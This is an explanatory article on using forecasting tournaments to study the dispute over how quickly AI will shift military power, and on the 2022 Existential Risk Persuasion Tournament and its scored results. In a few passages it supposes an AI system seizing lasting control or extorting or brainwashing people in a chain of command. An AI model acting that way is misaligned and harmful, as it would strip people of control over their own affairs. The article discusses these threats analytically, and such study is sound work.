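# Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over how fast AI will change military power

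## The dispute over military AI and the methods for studying it

In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Most early tournaments covered elections, wars and treaties a few months away. Organisers have since tried the format on people who disagree about large and distant dangers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

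The disagreement over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change military power, or the military AI pace dispute, could be studied the same way. Defense analysts, who study military forces, procurement and strategy in or out of government, mostly expect slow and uneven change. AI-risk researchers study catastrophic dangers from advanced AI, and many of them expect rapid progress. Some think that whichever country leads could, within years, get too far ahead for any rival to catch up.

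The dispute combines three questions: how soon AI with the relevant abilities will exist, how fast armed forces will adopt it, and how much it will then change the balance between great powers. The probability of a major shift is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose two people each give a 9% chance that AI will upend the balance between the United States and China by 2035. The first thinks the capability is 90% likely to arrive in time, gives armed forces a 20% chance of adopting it if it does, and then gives a 50% chance of a decisive effect (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09). The second puts arrival at 30% and adoption at 60%, with the same 50% chance of a decisive effect (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09). Their overall forecasts match, but they disagree about almost everything that either could observe in the next few years. Two people can just as easily agree about the technology and reach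 very different overall forecasts, and much of the published dispute looks like that.

### How soon the capability arrives

The usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as very capable people, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, gives one of the shortest timelines in print. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. He argues that large neural networks keep improving with more computing power and data, and that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and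 error, can still be scaled up much further. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from a group that has since revised its dates, call superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible".

The short timelines rest on an argument about automated research, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct from its proponents' writings in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Proponents argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers will no longer limit progress, and if chips or energy become the limit, AI can help to relieve that too. Each gain speeds up the next, so the leader pulls further ahead, and even a small lead at the threshold becomes one that nobody can close. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think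 the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimates have since moved sharply earlier.

Defense analysts dispute the timing of AGI less than one might expect. James Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter appears alongside Brundage's, writes that his arguments do not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, raises a different objection in the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He says there may be no single moment of arrival, because people stop calling something AI once computers can do it. If he is right, a date for AGI's arrival would be hard to forecast.

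Forecasts also need separate arrival dates for digital and physical work, because much of war is physical. Brundage's prediction covers only digital work and takes no position on robotics. The fullest recent account of the physical side is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Ukraine has strong reasons to automate, yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

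### How fast armed forces adopt it

The spread of military technology is the defense analysts' area of expertise. Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", as Steckler summarises it, holds that this spread depends on both money and how much an organization must change to use the technology at scale. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding adds that states gain a transformative advantage by spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it first is not enough.

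Several US cases show how slowly a military can change. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In Iraq in 2006 it paired Apache helicopters with drones, and a commander put the mission success rate at up to 95%, compared with 80% for helicopters alone. The Army then spent 2014 to 2025 trying to adapt an ageing reconnaissance drone, the Shadow, to support the Apache, while units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Testing can also take years. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to retire it in 2024. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

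Steckler sorts such obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of the use of force. The grouping is most useful for judging which obstacles a major war would remove. Political resistance would probably fall first, followed closely by procurement rules. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Culture would change once the military suffered real losses. Industrial limits would last longest, since the United States depends on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and many low-end chips, and new factories take time to build however urgent the need. Doctrine and training would also be slow to change. A forecast about adoption therefore depends heavily on whether a war comes first, and few of the essays on either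 side specify which case they mean.

There is also evidence that the military can adopt AI quickly. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, reports that the Pentagon's in-house generative AI platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defense workforce, about six months after launch. The Pentagon went from order to launch in 54 days. According to one official, computer vision raised the number of targets that the Maven targeting system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. Physical weapons can also be fielded quickly. The LUCAS attack drone, reverse-engineered from an Iranian design, flew in combat less than a year after its maker won the contract.

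How much these figures show depends on what adoption means. A user count shows that people log in, but not that a brigade fights differently. Steckler points out that the faster strikes on Iran have been hard to turn into strategic success. According to an article in the defense journal War on the Rocks, the Pentagon cleared away many barriers to AI over 18 months, but broad integration is harder and will decide the competition. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise argues that the American gap lies in institutions rather than technology.

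AI-risk researchers have two replies. Brundage grants that procurement, risk aversion and a bias toward human control may slow adoption, but expects competition to make delay intolerable. The second, more radical reply is that past technologies depended on human organizations to adopt them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could design the weapons, run the factories and do much of the planning itself. Adoption would then no longer be a separate hurdle in the arithmetic above, because it would largely follow from the arrival of the capability. Fearon answers that before any unit can use a brilliant design for a drone swarm, factories still have to build it, and people with conflicting preferences and private information have to make thousands of small decisions. Historical base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past) can't resolve this disagreement, because every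 past case involves a technology that could not help to deploy itself.

### How much it changes the balance

The strongest claim in this dispute is that the leader in AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The technology must increase military power extremely rapidly or discontinuously, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. It must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

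Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a billion superintelligent scientists would leave older militaries "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He writes that better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines, and that robot factories would produce interceptors by the million. He acknowledges unknown frictions but holds that a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more measured about how AI would change military power. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI scaling continues unchecked, and they warn that China might use force to stop the United States if it saw an overwhelming military gap opening.

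Fearon argues that it would be hard for AI to overcome nuclear deterrence. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces and economy relative to its enemies'. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that security, an AI-enabled attacker would need a disarming strike that works the first time, without any chance to rehearse it, against an opponent who can add decoys, randomize and cut command systems off from outside networks. Even perfect missile defense would not be enough, because a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

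Fearon argues that AGI will not let a state seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. The argument is persuasive within its limits, which Fearon states fairly. It leaves room for large shifts in conventional war, and Fearon concedes having no answer to an AI that could extort or brainwash the people in the chain of command. The AI leader might also bypass the nuclear question by pulling ahead through economic growth alone, a possibility that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores and describes as speculative. A RAND study of the same issue contrasts the view that rivals imitate the leader and catch up with the view that AGI might let a leader entrench itself for good, and criticizes the debate for often relying on competing intuitions.

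Other defense analysts break the military balance into parts. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Aschenbrenner's claim about submarines is a prediction that finding will beat hiding. Burdette recommends, among other things, using AI for deception, which makes sense only if forces can still hide.

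### People who fit neither camp

The two labels describe tendencies, and many writers don't fit them. Paul Scharre of CNAS is a defense analyst, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work for the point that good ideas still have to get through procurement and production. Yet in CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), he expects a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outruns human comprehension. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, predicts that AGI will emerge within a decade or sooner and calls for the military to prepare for it. Steckler, who makes the most detailed case for slow adoption, works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

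A tournament that only counted how many people belong to each of two camps would miss positions like the following. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, accepts that AGI is coming and argues that a quick, open arrival would be safer than a long period of guessing at rivals' progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. Many AI-risk researchers reject the idea of a national winner. In what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, nobody controls superintelligence, so no state gains the advantage from it.

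### Forecasts, resolution and scores

People can disagree in essays for years without anyone being proved wrong. Forecasting methods try to prevent this by replacing claims like "AI could soon transform warfare" with the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. A single forecast can rarely be judged right or wrong, since events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Over many forecasts, though, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

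A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, which sets in advance how the question will be settled and from what source. Replicator's stated goal, for example, was "multiple thousands" of systems, which might mean 2,000 or 3,000. A usable question would ask whether the Pentagon will have delivered at least 2,000 Replicator systems to military units by 31 August 2025. The rule would then say whether a signed contract counts as delivery, whose figures will be used, and what happens if those figures are secret. Secrecy is a problem for military questions more often than for most others.

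Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a grade. The commonest is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Replicator delivered hundreds, so the question above resolves to no. A forecaster who had said 80% scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, one who had said 20% scores 0.04, and one who had shrugged and said 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes, which doubles these numbers, so published scores are not always comparable.)

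Because the score squares each error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, reporting q while believing p adds (q − p)² to the expected score.

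The Brier score is much weaker at distinguishing forecasts of rare events. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen, their scores differ by only about 0.0001, even though the first estimate is a hundred times the second and the stakes are enormous.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate on short-run geopolitical questions in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a contest that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015 to find better forecasts than intelligence analysts' usual methods gave. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts of world events. After each year, the project put roughly the top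 2% together in small teams. These forecasters kept their lead the following year and in some respects extended it. If their scores had been due to luck, they should have slipped back toward the average.

Superforecasters earned that label on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and nobody has shown that their skill carries over to a question about 2050. Organisers recruit domain experts for their professional knowledge of a risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and these experts may never have had a forecast scored. The two groups sometimes discuss military AI with each other. In *Interview with a Drone Expert on the Future of AI Warfare*, superforecasters working with the forecasting group Sentinel question Scharre about command and control.

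### Adversarial collaboration

Forecasting scores take years to accumulate, and the loser can always say that the questions missed the point. Adversarial collaboration addresses that complaint by having the opponents design the test together and agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's view.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and argued in 2003 that it could make science more cumulative, but the practice is older. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) lists a 1988 example in which two researchers with conflicting results about goal setting jointly designed experiments to resolve the conflict. In 2001, Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration with a critic of his work on errors in probability judgment, with Mellers as arbiter.

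Isch and colleagues also asked 29 participants from 13 such projects about their experience. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, largely because the two sides argued at length over definitions and methods. Still, conflicts were mild, and most would do it again. Few gave up their original theory. One participant remarked that people do not change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." All the respondents came from projects that had been published or were close to publication, so their answers are probably more favorable than those of participants in general.

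Those were mostly laboratory sciences, where adversaries can agree on an experiment and run it. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will overturn the military balance between the United States and China. The adversaries instead have to find nearer-term events that their theories predict differently, write resolution rules for them, and record beforehand how much each outcome would shift their view of the distant question.

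## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and domain experts debated the chances that humanity would survive the century. The institute paid them both for forecasting and for writing explanations that changed other people's minds. The two groups still disagreed widely about the danger from AI after four months.

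### Why ordinary tournaments struggle with distant risks

Organisers can score a tournament about next year's elections within months, but nobody can score forecasts of whether a pandemic will wipe out humanity by 2100 in time to learn from them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suspect that the delay also makes the forecasts worse. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell fastest among experts devoted to one big theory who made five-year forecasts in their own field, and he blamed the long wait for feedback. Organisers can ask about nearer events instead, but those events may have little to do with the catastrophe they want to forecast.

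The Brier score barely separates forecasts of rare events, even when the event happens. If one forecaster had given a catastrophe a 1% chance and another 0.01%, they would score 0.980 and 0.9998 if it happened. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the two would score −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had called the event impossible would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

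A probability alone seldom persuades a government to act, but ordinary tournaments reward only the probability. The proposal was to score an explanation by how much it changed its readers' accuracy, measured as each reader's Brier score before reading minus the score afterwards, averaged over all readers. Suppose a reader gives an event a 30% chance, reads a rationale and moves to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the writer gains 0.24. If it does not happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the writer loses 0.16. This score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so a question about 2100 can't be scored this way until 2100.

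To choose questions, they proposed conditional trees, which break a distant outcome into nearer events that might lead to it. An "evidence ratio" measures how useful a branching event is. It is the gap between the average forecasts of the outcome with and without the event, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. In one of their illustrations, the event is AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, and the outcome is very fast economic growth by 2045. Forecasters give that growth a 45% chance if the event happens and 10% if it does not. If opinions within each branch typically vary by about 10 percentage points, the ratio is 35/10, or 3.5. If the event is instead the Red Sox winning the World Series, the growth forecast is 15% either way, and the ratio is zero.

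### Reciprocal scoring

The most important remedy for the tournament was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. It gives feedback within days on questions that will not resolve for decades. Suppose five members of Team B put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 10%, for a median of 2%. A member of Team A who predicted a median of 3% is off by one percentage point, for a squared error of 1, while a teammate who predicted 12% has a squared error of 100.

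This scoring method does not depend on the true answer, so forecasters may seem to have no reason to look for it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) respond with an example in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same number, whichever it is, they all win and nobody gains by changing their answer. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie can match her only by doing it too, so the three can no longer win by agreeing on zero or 100 million.

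The argument therefore depends on having honest, hard-working forecasters in the pool, which is one reason to recruit people with good track records. It also assumes that all serious inquiry leads to the same answer. In the paper's formal model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, so her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. If everyone draws unbiased evidence from the same source, those two quantities are equal and she reports her belief. But if a researcher believes the risk from AI is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives both aims equal weight, her best report is 6%.

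The tournament asked participants for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what other participants would say, so a minority view could still appear in the data even when the people who held it knew that an opposing camp existed.

The experimental support for reciprocal scoring is decent but narrow. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to predict ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that it would be judged by Brier scores, another that its answers would be compared with those of a superforecaster panel, and a control group that accuracy would not count. On the main measure, a standardized error on which lower is better, the typical participant scored −0.53 under Brier scoring and −0.52 under reciprocal scoring, a difference well within chance. The control group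 scored −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). The 17 superforecasters beat both groups on the main measure, with −0.87.

Predicting what good forecasters will say can be about as effective a discipline as predicting the weather, at least over three or four weeks and on subjects in which nobody has a professional stake. The experiment could not show whether it works over eighty years among people who disagree on matters of principle.

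A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions with no observable answer. Two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how thirteen policies or bundles of policies would change American COVID-19 deaths. They were asked to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else held equal. Without that instruction, a forecaster who thinks governments impose mask mandates only when many people are dying could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, while still believing that masks save lives. The teams reached similar recommendations. Teams can also agree because they share a mistake, as the 2022 proposal acknowledges, and reciprocal scoring alone cannot distinguish that from agreement on the right answer.

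### Participants, questions and stages

The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to state their views on existential risk and apply by 13 May 2022. It promised to team superforecasters with specialists on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. The 169 people who took part included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some of the institute's own later summaries swap the two figures. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements.

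Participants faced 59 questions with horizons of 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100, so that researchers could eventually check whether people who did well on the early questions also did well on the later ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the organisers split existential catastrophe into extinction, meaning a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These definitions are easy to resolve, but they exclude cases where a state or an AI system seizes lasting control of the world without mass killing, which many writers on military AI fear.

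Participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, where the two groups argued directly. In the last stage, each team saw another team's forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own. This order let researchers see whether people changed their minds through thinking alone, talking with their own group, arguing with the other group, or seeing another team's conclusions.

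The organisers paid participants for taking part and for performance. They could score questions that resolved soon against events. For the distant ones, the institute experimented with bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It hoped these two skills were early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster, but nobody will know for a long time whether they are.

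### The forecasts for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the main results, and the full report breaks them down by cause. The figures below are medians, and the expert figure for each cause comes from specialists in that cause.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
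| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups nearly agreed on natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and both put the chance of extinction from them at a few thousandths of one percent. These risks have the best historical record, since geologists and astronomers can count past eruptions and impacts. AI has no such record, and the groups' estimates for it were the furthest apart in percentage points.

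The gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from nuclear war was much smaller than their gap on AI in percentage points, but almost as large as a ratio. The experts' estimate was 2.6 points higher for AI and about half a point higher for nuclear war, which made it about eight times the superforecasters' estimate for AI and more than seven times for nuclear war. For someone deciding how to split a fixed budget among risks, the ratios matter as much as the points. The groups disagreed about how dangerous the century is in general, and disagreed further about AI.

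Participants who gave a high estimate of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the three threats work in quite different ways. Something broader than knowledge of machine learning must explain this pattern, perhaps a general view of how fragile civilization is or a willingness to assign large probabilities to things that have never happened.

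The forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of their group's median. The lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because part of the pattern may come from the method. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate is likely to guess too high about everyone else. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts. That error does not show whether their own forecasts of AI risk were wrong.

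### Closer on dates than on danger

The two groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about extinction, where their estimates differed eightfold. To forecast the arrival of AGI, participants predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. The median expert said 2046 and the median superforecaster said 2060, both of which look late now.

Rough arithmetic suggests that different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk. If superforecasters gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and put the total risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, their forecasts imply a risk of at most about 0.76% if AGI arrives by 2060 (0.38% ÷ 0.5). This is only a guide, because group medians do not have to multiply neatly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters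 gave extinction from AI a 1% chance if AGI or a similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. That was more than four times the 0.225% they gave in the same survey without that condition, but only a third of what AI experts gave without assuming that AGI would come early.

These groups mostly disagreed about the effect of the technology once it exists, which is the last step in the chain described earlier for military AI. Shorter timelines would have moved the superforecasters' estimates toward the experts', but not all the way. If the tournament had covered only arrival dates, the two groups would have nearly agreed.

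The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so there was no agreed event in the next few years that one side expected and the other thought unlikely. Morris and the institute list better early-warning indicators among the priorities for what to do next.

### Four months of argument

The two sides were still as far apart as the table shows when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, after a stage devoted to mixed teams and another devoted to outside opinions. If they had regarded each other as equally well informed, they might have met at a little over 1%, the midpoint of 0.38% and 3% on a ratio scale. Experts would then have cut their estimate by almost two-thirds, and superforecasters would have nearly tripled theirs. In the survey that followed, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.225%, lower than their 0.38%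 in the tournament. The survey was a separate exercise, so this does not necessarily mean that they had changed their minds, but it shows no drift toward the experts.

Karger and colleagues conclude in their journal article that neither side materially changed the other's views, and suggest that participants looked for confirmation of what they already thought. The institute added in its announcement that even the most active participants, who had a financial incentive to persuade others, rarely changed their minds.

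Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who worried more about AI than most of the others, thought the early discussion was probably moderately productive. But he said the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months and produced very little after the first couple of weeks. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, the problem began to look solvable. McCluskey thought the person probably had other, equally serious objections that they never described.

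This anecdote is better evidence than the medians of why views moved so little. Persuasion worked when two people found a specific obstacle and one of them could answer it. Each sceptic may have had half a dozen such obstacles, and the tournament's format gave nobody a reason to list them.

### Criticisms of the sample

McCluskey also reported that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers seemed to have chosen experts who had respectable publications on AI risk or another catastrophic risk, a much wider group than people who build AI systems. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read by people interested in forecasting, quoted McCluskey's account at length, and the complaint became a standard one. McCluskey saw only a fraction of the 169 participants, so he could have missed some specialists. But if he was broadly right, the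 superforecasters heard the case for AI risk mainly from people with little more technical knowledge than they had, which makes it less surprising that they were not impressed.

The tournament's report warns that its experts do not represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruiting was difficult, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that the experts who signed up and stayed must have been unusually open to strange ideas, since a months-long tournament is an odd thing for a busy academic to join, whereas superforecasters do it for fun. The commenter suggested testing the personalities of both groups and adding a third group of ordinary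 academics.

This criticism is in tension with McCluskey's. If the experts came disproportionately from a movement already worried about AI, their 3% may be higher than a random sample of AI researchers would give. If they lacked technical depth, better-qualified experts might have argued the case more effectively and raised the superforecasters' estimates. Both can be true, in which case the tournament is rather weak evidence of how far apart two representative groups would have ended up. It still shows that two groups of intelligent people did not converge after being brought together.

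Two participants also questioned the superforecasters' credentials. One, a reader of Alexander's blog, claimed that the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and the other suspected that the selection had not been strict. Both accounts are anonymous recollections, and it is hard to know how reliable they are.

### Fading effort and thin argument

Participants' complaints about low effort are more consistent. Damien Laird wrote a detailed post-mortem, and a teammate who endorsed it recalled careless answers. Some people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A member of another group said only about a third of the team joined the discussion.

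Part of the trouble was the amount of work. A participant who commented under the announcement spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Written comment threads had never changed another participant's mind, and he kept wanting to set up calls. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few points that the whole disagreement depended on, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

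Low effort is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the institute found that even the most active participants, who did the reading and wrote comments, changed their forecasts very little. But they worked in the same slow threads, on the same long list of questions, and often with teammates who had stopped replying. Their results show that more effort within this format would not have helped much, though not what effect a few days of in-person discussion would have had.

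Several critics worried that the numbers people saw before they answered might have influenced their forecasts. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and a commenter suggested that experts had stayed near that figure. A survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament supports this concern. The median respondent gave extinction a 5% chance when the question used percentages, but a 1 in 15 million chance when it used odds and included examples of rare events.

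An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of that effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among participants, because most experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but as the critic replied, an effect of nearly a millionfold could shrink a great deal and still be much larger than an eightfold disagreement. The institute had not run the test on either group. Until someone does, the order of the two groups' estimates is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

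Evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, examined the full report and asked for more statistical measures and more formal inference. The groups were small enough that some of the finer comparisons between medians rest on few people. The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the journal version left out several of their larger suggestions, including the extra statistics.

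The Forecasting Research Institute acted on the complaint about exposure. If superforecasters had dismissed AI risk because they had seen only a hurried, second-hand version of the argument, longer contact with better-informed opponents should narrow the gap. The institute tested this in 2023 through an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about AI, which *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes. After eight weeks of discussion, the two sides were still far apart.

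## How the forecasts had turned out by 2026

By the middle of 2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had reached their deadlines, so the organisers could score the predictions. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and AI. The tournament had 172 questions in all, presumably counting each deadline separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

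### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

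Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

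An average over 38 questions can hide poor forecasts on the few that matter to the AI dispute. Overall, the no-change rule did at least as well as the typical participant, though it must have missed every gain in the table below. The table gives the probability each group had put on the result that AI systems achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
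| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the median expert had expected this to happen in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

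For someone who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress, multiplying the four ratios in the table (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. Those odds are far too high, because the four results are not independent evidence. The same surge in language models was behind all of them. The results still clearly favor the experts, but the experts were also surprised, since they had given the actual results only about one chance in four.

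The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

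The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate for software and less accurate for equipment that companies had to finance and build. Two fields are too few to establish a rule, but the military dispute has a similar divide. AI capability may advance as quickly as benchmark scores rose, but armed forces may be slow to adopt it, as happened with carbon capture.

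### Accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserved trust. They sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

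Part of the reason may be that participants differed too little in accuracy for the test to reveal much of a correlation with their risk estimates. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. But predicting next year's benchmark scores and judging the danger of a technology that does not yet exist may be different skills, in which case having more resolved questions won't help much.

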